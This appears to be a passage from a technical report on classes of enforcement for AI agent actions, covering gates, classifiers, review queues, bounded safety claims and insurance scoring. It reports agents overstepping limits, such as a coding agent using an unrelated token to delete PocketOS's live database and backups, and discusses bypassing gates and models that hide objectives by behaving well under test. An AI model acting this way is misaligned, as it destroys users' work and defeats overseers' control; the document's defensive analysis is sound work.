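Acts must pass through the ledger, much as they must pass through a gate, because the ledger can't record those that bypass it. In their strictest runs, Dai and colleagues closed every network route except the one through the ledger's recorder. They also had to trust whoever operated the ledger, though the model provider's own copies of all 708 calls in those runs matched the ledger's records exactly.

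A component that every action must pass through before it leaves the system is also a good place for a gate. Zhao suggests having the mail gateway check for an approval before it delivers each email. A company that already keeps a complete independent record may therefore need only a modest change to prevent some of the violations it now detects.

### When noticing a violation limits the harm

A person or program must notice a violation before anything can be done for the victim. A response can then prevent further damage, but it can repair existing damage only if the effect is reversible. In recent incidents, this sequence failed at different points.

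- **Nobody noticed.** The two agents in Ye and Tan's example ran up their bill over eleven days. Anyone watching the cost could have stopped them on the first.
- **The damage was too fast.** According to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, Claude Code allegedly deleted a developer's files at that speed, or about 466 files a second. Even if an alert had led someone to stop it within 30 seconds, about 14,000 files would have been gone.
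- **The loss was permanent.** An agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished television season weeks before its release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. A loss like that is easy to notice, but noticing it does not bring the work back.

Data leaks combine the last two problems. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) mentions an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. Closing such a leak prevents further copying but cannot retrieve copies already made.

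Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* asks which agents most need monitoring that can act while they are still running. By "real-time failure detection" it means automated systems that follow an agent's behaviour, flag anything unusual, and then halt the agent or call in a person. The report names three factors:

| Factor | Greater need for real-time detection | Less need |
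|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Handling personal or financial data; changing critical code | Scheduling; summarizing |
| Reversibility | Payments; deletions; sent messages | Work in a test environment |
| What the design lets the agent do | Choosing and combining tools freely; memory that lasts between sessions | Fixed tools and workflows |

Both of the email assistant's tools, `send_email` and `transfer`, have effects that Partnership on AI classes as irreversible. A monitor that reacts only after either tool has finished therefore cannot undo a violation, though it can prevent later ones. Partnership on AI's report recommends checks before, during and across actions.

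Developers can also make effects easier to reverse. A deletion tool could move files to a holding folder for 30 days, and a mail server could hold each message for ten minutes before sending it. A response that takes five minutes could then stop an email that would otherwise have already gone out. The delay is acceptable for a letter to a landlord, but not for a one-time login code.

According to *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), having a second language model judge every step costs more than running the agent. The paper instead tested simple statistical monitors that learn from successful runs and need only microseconds per step. Across 2,823 runs, they caught 71% of failures, including loops, repeated tool errors and invented results, with the false alarm rate set at 5%. A theft disguised as a normal run would probably be harder to catch this way.

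### The review queue

An alert that waits for a person adds to the response time. Romanchuk and Bondar model this with a simple queue:

next backlog = max(0, current backlog + new items − review capacity).

Suppose a monitor produces 120 items an hour and the reviewers can handle 100. Starting from an empty queue, the backlog grows by 20 an hour and reaches 160 items after eight hours. If the reviewers take the oldest first, an item that arrives then waits 96 minutes before anyone opens it. At 90 items an hour there would be no backlog, so a modest increase in alerts can cause long delays in review.

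False alarms alone can fill the review queue. A monitor that wrongly flags 5% of harmless actions raises 120 false alarms for every 2,400 such actions. Raising the alert threshold until the rate falls to 4% cuts the false alarms to 96, which the reviewers can handle, but the monitor will usually miss more real violations.

According to Romanchuk and Bondar, a queue can be stable only if the average number of new items does not exceed capacity. An average exactly at capacity would still be risky, because a busy hour adds to the backlog while spare time in a quiet hour is lost. They also suggest estimating the number of new items from the agent's high-risk actions and any growth in its powers. On this model, a company that gives its agents new tools should expect more review work and either hire reviewers or slow the expansion. The model is a planning aid, and a company has to set its weights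 using its own incidents and tests.

Items also differ in how long they take to read. At 100 items an hour, a single reviewer has 36 seconds for each. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a system of five agents that had to find which two cities where US presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a 7,230-word log that would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

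Srikumar and Nguyen propose monitoring in tiers, with detailed logs and frequent review for an agent that checks loan applications and much less for one that summarizes meetings. Tiering can also reduce the computation that automatic monitoring needs. They report that Anthropic cut the extra computation for one set of safety classifiers from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a more intensive one only on what the light check flagged. Tiering leaves people less to review, but it makes them more likely to miss violations in the lower tiers.

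### Where detection is the better choice

Detection is the only option for outside agent services that supply only logs, but it can also be the better choice where a gate is possible. If a violation does little harm and is easy to undo, a gate that often blocks legitimate work may do more harm than the violations it prevents.

Some errors become visible only when a person examines the whole run. Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory that was testing agents on data about fruit fly movement. One agent was supposed to average the speeds of all the flies but used the speed of a single fly instead. That speed happened to be close to the average, so the answer passed the laboratory's automatic test. The researchers found the mistake when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer. A gate that checked only the final number would have accepted the answer. Finding the mistake afterwards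 was soon enough because the researchers could repeat the analysis.

Srikumar and Nguyen argue more broadly that architectural limits depend on developers predicting failures, while monitoring is for the failures they cannot predict. This understates what a gate can do, because one with fail-safe defaults refuses any unlisted action, including those nobody thought of. But the argument holds for harm done through permitted actions, such as when an assistant emails the wrong month's accounts to an approved recipient. No rule forbids that email, and the first sign of trouble may be the recipient's reply.

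A violation found in this way can lead to a new rule. Kaptein and colleagues suggest using the results of log reviews in the checks that determine whether an agent may start its next task. The review comes too late to stop the run it examines, but it can keep the agent from starting another until someone fixes the fault.

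## Matching safety claims to the class of enforcement

A single AI system may make payments through an exact gate, send email through a classifier and run scripts that nothing checks. If its owner says only that the system is "governed", a customer cannot tell which protection applies to which action. Naming the class of enforcement for each channel makes the claim checkable, because the owner then has to state what that class covers and depends on.

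### The parts of a bounded claim

Zhao discusses a firm that claims "a person approves every external email". To check this claim, an auditor needs to know the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, which records count as evidence and who writes them, and the rule for deciding whether the claim is true. Zhao's rewritten claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of a particular policy. That policy requires a signed-in person to approve the recipient and the exact attachment before the email is sent.

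The new claim is narrower, since it leaves out emails without attachments and lets one approval cover a batch of documents for the same recipient. But evidence can now contradict it. In the example, the agent's log shows that a user confirmed one email in the chat window, while the server that issues approvals has no record of one. If the server's log is complete, this email alone contradicts the claim. Supporting the claim requires evidence about every email it covers. If some records are missing and the rest show no violation, the verdict is "undecidable".

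Zhao's claim concerns a month that has ended. A claim about enforcement also covers future actions, so it has to state the conditions under which the gate will keep working. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets out what such a claim should disclose. In the paper's design, an agent needs an *execution grant*, a single-use permission for one exact action. For example, an agent can get a grant to send Alice 7,500 units of a digital currency only if the transfer satisfies two policies, with limits of 10,000 and 9,000 units, and all the required evidence is valid. If the agent then changes the recipient to Bob, the grant no longer works. In each of 100 trials, exactly one of 32 simultaneous requests to use the same grant succeeded.

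The trials show that the test software applies the single-use rule correctly, but not that a real bank would reject a transfer without a grant. Wu and colleagues, who work for a security company, therefore require anyone making a claim about a deployment to state:

- which effects it protects
- which components can produce those effects
- where the system checks grants
- which components and keys it trusts
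- which other routes to the effects are closed
- which failures it leaves out

They also define four levels of conformance, from 0 to 3. Level 2 requires working single-use grants, and Level 3 adds independent checking and a published set of tests. Even at Level 3, an unguarded administrator's console outside the system could make the same transfers. To rule that out, they ask for a review of the deployment's architecture, credentials and keys, and an analysis of possible bypasses.

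A bounded claim therefore specifies the effects and their channel, the policy, the class of enforcement, the assumptions, the evidence and any exclusions. Some recent papers already limit their claims this way. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026), a design for controlling many agents at once, excludes from its claims actions that bypass its connected tools and operating-system checks. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026), which requires independent evidence before certain actions, covers only actions that someone has designated. Ray uses "certified" to mean either exact enforcement, given correct judgements of the facts, or a limit on risk under stated statistical assumptions, and explicitly says that it does not mean safety in general.

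### Log-only connections and uncovered routes

Two designs have rules for what a claim must leave out. Majid (2026), in *HGC*, proposes a contract for organizations that switch between AI providers. A *host*, which the organization controls, decides which actions may happen and keeps the records, while the agent software that proposes actions can be replaced. The contract's guarantees rest on three assumptions:

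- Every effect that the claim covers passes through the host.
- Nobody can secretly alter the host's records or restore an old version of them.
- After a crash, the host still knows which requests it may already have sent.

Under the contract, the host's agreement with each agent must disclose any effects the host cannot control and exclude them from the safety claim. Nobody may present a log-only mode, such as Schrock's "observe" mode, as a security boundary. Majid notes that Amazon's AgentCore gateway has both a log-only mode and one that blocks forbidden tool calls, so a safety claim about the gateway must specify which mode is in use.

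Majid also acknowledges what the contract does not guarantee. The host sends each approved request at most once, but the receiving service might still process it twice. If a reply gets lost, the host blocks related actions until someone finds out what happened, which may delay useful work. A coding agent with broad access to a command shell may reach other systems without going through the host. The contract so far has 13 proposed tests and no implementation, so a buyer could not yet learn much from a product being called "HGC-compatible".

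*ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026) describes a gate that compares each outgoing request with a signed, single-use approval. Its rules for moving from a trial to real enforcement require visible labels on observe-only connections and forbid counting uncovered routes as enforced.

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 actions that a policy applies to. Gates check 700 of them, 100 appear only in logs, and 200 are neither checked nor logged. The owner can say that gates checked 70% of attempts. Adding the logged actions to get 80% would confuse detection with enforcement, and leaving the 200 out of the total would hide them. To find those 200, the owner has to compare the gates' records with those of the services that received the requests. Even an accurate figure of 70% doesn't mean that the gates stop 70% of violations, since an attacker can choose an unchecked route every time.

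A coverage figure also needs a unit. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* measures coverage as the share of seven points in an agent's work at which a system can intervene. A system that can intervene only when an action is about to take effect scores one in seven, but it could still stop every forbidden payment, because that is the one point every payment has to pass.

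Wang applies the same caution to ZeroGate's prototype. In tests, it completed 4,800 uploads to cloud storage, and the stored files matched the approved ones. But the program that runs the agent's actions holds the credential, and Wang acknowledges that a malicious version of that program could bypass the gate. The uploads aren't evidence that the gate would withstand such an attack, because nobody tried to bypass it in the tests.

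### One deployment with four channels

Suppose a company expands the email assistant from the earlier examples. The assistant can now cause effects in four ways:

- It makes **payments** from one bank account. The bank accepts a transfer only with a single-use grant from a gate, which enforces the cap of €1,000 per recipient per day.
- It sends **email** with `send_email`. A classifier checks each message for personal data.
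- It runs programs through a **command shell**. A gate checks the command, but nothing checks what a program does once it has started.
- It asks an **outside agent** to book travel. The agent's supplier sends the company a log every night.

The company can make its strongest claim about payments.

| Part of the claim | Payments |
|---|---|
| Effects and channel | Transfers from one account at one bank |
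| Policy | At most €1,000 per recipient per day |
| Class | Strong enforcement |
| Assumptions | The bank rejects every transfer without a valid grant; only the gate can sign grants; the gate's clock and running totals are correct |
| Evidence | A review of the bank's settings and of access to the signing key; tests with missing, altered and reused grants |
| Left out | Other accounts; the total paid to all recipients; whether a recipient should get the money |

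The other channels support weaker claims.

| Channel | Class | Strongest supportable claim |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Partial enforcement | The gate checks every message sent with `send_email` and refuses it if the classifier flags it or does not answer. On messages like those in the company's test, it probably misses no more than about 8% of violations. |
| Command shell | Partial enforcement for direct commands; none for what programs do after they start | The gate refuses listed commands when the assistant requests them directly. A permitted program may still cause the same effects. |
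| Outside agent | Detection only | The company reviews the supplier's log each morning and can find violations that appear in it. It cannot stop them or show that the log is complete. |

The 8% comes from an invented test in which the classifier missed 10 of 200 violating emails, or 5%. The true miss rate could be higher, but with 95% confidence it is at most just over 8%. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, requires using the higher figure and fixing the threshold in advance. If the company had set its threshold at 7%, the classifier would fail, even though it missed only 5% of the test emails. Neither figure applies to an attacker who rewords messages until one gets through.

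The class of enforcement depends on the rule as well as the channel. A rule that the assistant may email only approved recipients can be tested exactly, so the company could claim strong enforcement for `send_email`, but the assistant would then be unable to write to anyone new. Similarly, *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* rates a purchasing agent's rule that only approved vendors may receive purchase orders as highly enforceable, and it recommends giving the agent only purchasing tools and limited credentials.

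A weak channel can also undermine a claim about another channel. If a script can contact an outside mail server, the company can no longer claim to screen all of the assistant's email, only the messages sent with `send_email`. The payment claim still holds, because the bank requires a grant whichever program requests the transfer. That claim would fail if a script could read the gate's signing key or find another credential that the bank accepts.

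In April 2026, a coding agent reportedly deleted the live database of PocketOS, a software company. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the public reports. The agent had instructions to leave the live system alone. When it ran into a credential problem in a test environment, it searched the code for a solution and found an access token created for another purpose. The token also allowed deletions, and the agent used it to delete the live database. The backups were on the same storage volume, so the same call deleted them too.

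The company therefore cannot say, "The system cannot cause unauthorized effects," because nothing in the deployment prevents a script from uploading a customer file to a website. The word "unauthorized" is also unclear without a policy. A €900 transfer to a fraudster complies with the cap, but the user is unlikely to consider it authorized. Even "the system cannot make unauthorized payments" would be too broad, because the outside agent may pay for travel with a company card.

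### Tests that would lower a class

Wang recommends two tests before claiming enforcement, which are trying to bypass the gate with the agent's real credentials and then switching the gate off to see whether actions still go through. The table adapts these tests to the four channels.

| Channel | Test | Result that weakens the claim | What the company can still claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | Request a transfer without a grant, using every credential the assistant can reach | The bank pays | Partial enforcement |
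| Payments | Send two requests at once that together exceed the cap | The bank pays both | Partial enforcement |
| Payments | Restore the gate's database from a backup and reuse an old grant | The bank pays again | Partial enforcement |
| Email | Send a message that the classifier flags | The message goes out and the company gets an alert | Detection only |
| Command shell | Request a forbidden command directly | The command runs and appears in a log | Detection only |
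| Outside agent | Compare the log with the airline's invoices | A booking is missing from the log | Detection only for bookings that the supplier logs |

In a test similar to the one with simultaneous payments, eight programs competed for a budget of three actions, and ZeroGate admitted exactly three. Wang acknowledges that a signed approval cannot protect a database if someone restores a copy from before the approval was used, and the backup test addresses this weakness.

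One failed test can lower the enforcement class, but passing tests is not enough to establish strong enforcement, for the reason Anderson gave about tiger teams. The company also needs an argument based on the architecture, such as a review showing that the bank accepts only the gate's grants. Majid adds that a test suite should include legitimate work, because a system that refuses everything would pass many of the safety tests.

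### Older assurance scales

For decades, engineers have graded security and safety on scales that measure different things. The US Department of Defense published the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, or Orange Book, in 1983, and the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, later replaced it. IEC 61508 is an international standard for safety-related industrial control systems.

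| Scale | Levels, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Orange Book | D: minimal protection; C1: discretionary security protection; C2: controlled access protection; B1: labelled security protection; B2: structured protection; B3: security domains; A1: verified design |
| Common Criteria | EAL1: functionally tested; EAL2: structurally tested; EAL3: methodically tested and checked; EAL4: methodically designed, tested and reviewed; EAL5: semiformally designed and tested; EAL6: semiformally verified design and tested; EAL7: formally verified design and tested |
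| IEC 61508, for functions needed only rarely | SIL 1: fails 1–10% of the times it is needed; SIL 2: 0.1–1%; SIL 3: 0.01–0.1%; SIL 4: 0.001–0.01% |

The Orange Book's ratings combine what a system prevents with how thoroughly it has been checked. At C2, users decide who may read their files, while at B1 the system also enforces security labels that users cannot override. B3 requires a reference monitor that meets Anderson's conditions. A1 adds no protection beyond B3, but it requires formal specification and verification of the design.

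Under the Common Criteria, a document called the security target describes what a product should do and what it assumes about its surroundings. The Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) indicates only how thoroughly evaluators checked the product against that document. Windows 2000 reached EAL4 in 2002 under a set of requirements that assumed well-managed users with no hostile intent, so a buyer who expected determined attackers would have learned little from the rating alone.

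In IEC 61508, a safety integrity level (SIL) applies to one safety function, such as closing a valve when the pressure gets too high, and not to a whole plant. A class of enforcement should likewise apply to one channel and one rule. Anthropic's action classifier missed 17% of dangerous actions in a small test, so it would not reach even SIL 1. This rough comparison probably favours the classifier, because the standard's percentages mainly describe equipment that fails by chance, whereas an attacker looks for the cases that a classifier gets wrong.

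Some newer scales for AI also grade the evidence separately. *R-BED* has four levels for a control:

- **L0, present:** the control exists.
- **L1, designed:** a review has found that it works outside the model's judgement, fails safely and leaves the model no way around it.
- **L2, observed:** it has met its threshold in tests.
- **L3, verified:** an independent party has checked the test evidence.

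A control that only its own team has measured can reach L2 at most. In the four-channel example, the shell gate would stay at L0, because the model can use scripts to get around it. The payment gate would also be at L0 until somebody reviewed it, however good its design. Stating both the class and the evidence level would keep a buyer from mistaking a promising design for a tested one.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) limits what can be claimed at each level. At Level 1, a named owner vouches for the information, but the profile cannot imply that anyone has tested it. Level 2 requires a signed and reproducible profile but does not support a claim of independence. Level 3 adds an independent assessor but does not support comparisons with other systems.

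### Behavioural tests and claims of absence

A class of enforcement describes what an architecture does with a model's actions. Laws and safety policies increasingly call for evidence about the model itself, such as whether it has hidden objectives. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026), Seth and Sankarapu argue that behavioural tests cannot show that such a property is absent.

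Two models illustrate their argument. One has no hidden objective. The other has one, but behaves well whenever it recognizes a test. If it always recognizes tests, both models produce the same results, so an evaluator cannot tell them apart from these results, even by running more tests of the same kind. *Governable Individuals* (2026) similarly argues that when a robot's identity is checked by its behaviour, a fixed set of tests certifies only the behaviour that those tests probe.

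Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim *fragile* if an independent party cannot repeat the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. Behavioural tests can measure bias or show that a model has a certain ability, but showing that it has no hidden objective requires some evidence from inside the model.

Researchers compared the access needed to produce the evidence that 21 laws, guidelines and similar documents accept with the access that outside evaluators typically had in 2024 and 2025. The difference is the *audit gap*. It was especially wide for the catastrophic-risk claims in California's SB-53 and narrowest for Singapore's AI Verify, which includes many properties that ordinary tests can measure. The ratings depend partly on judgement, and the researchers checked only four of the 21 documents against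 the original legal text, so the comparison is better evidence that a gap exists than of its exact size.

They respond to five counterarguments:

- **Good tests and a careful safety case are enough, as in aviation.** They agree for properties that tests can measure, but argue that physics limits how an aircraft can fail in a way that has no equivalent for advanced AI.
- **Methods for examining a model's internals are too immature.** They accept that these methods cannot yet settle the matter, and propose a voluntary trial. They cite a study in which simple detectors, reading a model's internal activity, caught 95–99% of deceptive answers with 1% false alarms.
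- **Internal evidence could become just as fragile.** They call this the strongest objection. Their answer is to combine three kinds of internal evidence and, if independent checkers still cannot reproduce the results, to make the legal claims narrower.
- **The real problem is access.** They reply that the access evaluators get is mostly to a model's behaviour, and that full access would not make its internals easy to interpret.
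- **Controls around the model can limit risk whatever its objectives are.** They agree, but point out that many laws ask about the model and not about the controls.

Seth and Sankarapu's central argument is sound for a model that always recognizes tests. It is weaker for a model that sometimes fails to recognize them, because tests would then have some chance of exposing it. In that case, a long series of good results would be evidence of safety, though not proof. Seth and Sankarapu say they would revise their view if behavioural tests routinely caught hidden objectives before release.

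Strong enforcement makes some of these claims about the model unnecessary. The payment cap holds whether or not the model has a hidden objective, so the company can make its payment claim without settling that question. But the company cannot cite the cap as evidence that the model has no hidden objective. Where enforcement is only partial, as with the shell, the model's objectives still matter a great deal.

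### Scoring controls for insurance

An insurer needs to know what limited a system before it caused a loss, and whether anyone can reconstruct what happened. Leung and colleagues score control, evidence and insurance response from 0 to 3 each in a framework called CER.

| Score | Control | Evidence | Insurance response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No enforceable limit, or only a prompt or written policy | No usable reconstruction | No clear cover |
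| 1 | Incomplete limits, or limits that the system can bypass | Incomplete or unconnected logs | Existing policies might respond |
| 2 | Limits in regular, monitored use | Connected records of the main steps | Specific cover with restrictions |
| 3 | Limits measured continuously, with detection of bypasses | Records good enough to support a claim | Explicit cover for this kind of loss |

The control score is the lowest of the scores for three kinds of failure: misuse by a legitimate user, misbehaviour by the model and manipulation from outside. So a good defence against prompt injection can't make up for a missing limit on the model. Leung and colleagues consider a risk ready to transfer to an insurer only if control, evidence and insurance response all score at least 2.

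None of their three example cases qualifies. PocketOS scores 0 for control because only instructions restricted the agent's access to the live database. It scores 2 for evidence and 1 for insurance. They give the same scores to a 2025 incident in which Replit's coding agent deleted records during a code freeze. In the third case, Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, and a tribunal ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars. That case scores 1 in all three categories, partly because nothing tied the chatbot's answers to the airline's policy.

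CER scores do not correspond directly to classes of enforcement. The shell gate would score at most 1 for control because scripts can bypass it. The payment gate could score 2 or 3, but so could a well-monitored email classifier, even though the classifier misses some violations. A high score therefore shows that a company runs its controls carefully, but the controls may still let some violations through.

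Leung and colleagues have not tested the framework on insurance claims, and they describe the threshold of 2 as a design choice. They also warn that if a score of 2 led to cheaper insurance, companies would have a reason to keep only favourable records. They suggest outside audits or checks by the insurer as a remedy.

### Marketing, updates and bad policies

Classes of enforcement could become marketing labels. A vendor might advertise "strong enforcement" on the basis of one harmless channel, much as a buyer might see "EAL4" without the assumptions behind it. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for security products that control agents, tries to prevent this by letting a product call itself "AARM-compliant" only if it meets all six mandatory requirements. Other products must list the requirements they meet. These rules help only if somebody checks the claims.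 A stronger remedy is to require vendors to state a class for every known channel, including those without any enforcement, so that they cannot report only the best one. Buyers may still read only the label, but a competitor or auditor could then identify a false entry.

Another objection is that an update can make a true claim false. The design by Wu and colleagues partly addresses this by recording in each grant the policy versions that applied and requiring a new grant if either policy changes before the agent uses it. But this check would not detect a new tool that pays with a company card without requiring a grant. Wang also points out that a gate's stored policy can match an approval even though both are out of date. The company therefore has to tie its claim to a particular configuration and repeat the tests whenever a tool, credential or policy changes. Until the new tests pass, it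 can make the claim only about the old configuration.

The most fundamental objection is that strong enforcement does not fix a bad policy. If someone enters a fraudster's account as an approved recipient, an exact gate will reliably let payments to it through. Wu and colleagues accept this. In their design, everyday policies can only tighten the main policy, but the design does not show that the main policy is right. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* likewise acknowledges that an agent could pursue a harmful goal through steps that are each permitted.

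Exact enforcement can make a bad rule more harmful. A lenient clerk might make an exception to the cap for an urgent payment to a hospital, but the gate will block it. The class of enforcement describes only how reliably the system applies a rule. Stating the exact rule in the safety claim at least lets people criticize it before an accident, but the company still needs a separate argument that the rule is good and an authorized way to make exceptions.

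### Whether classes reduce overclaiming

No study appears to have tested whether naming a class of enforcement leads developers to make more accurate claims. The closest result is the experiment in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, but it measured how a system handled actions, not what its owner said about it. Leung and colleagues have also not yet tested whether different people would give the same case the same CER scores.

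An experiment would be fairly easy to run: researchers could give engineers the same architecture and ask half of them to describe its safety freely and half to state the enforcement class, assumptions and exclusions for every channel. Reviewers who knew the architecture's flaws could then count the unsupported statements in each group's descriptions. Other readers could use the descriptions to say which actions they believed the system would stop. Their answers would show whether the extra detail helps anyone besides the writers.
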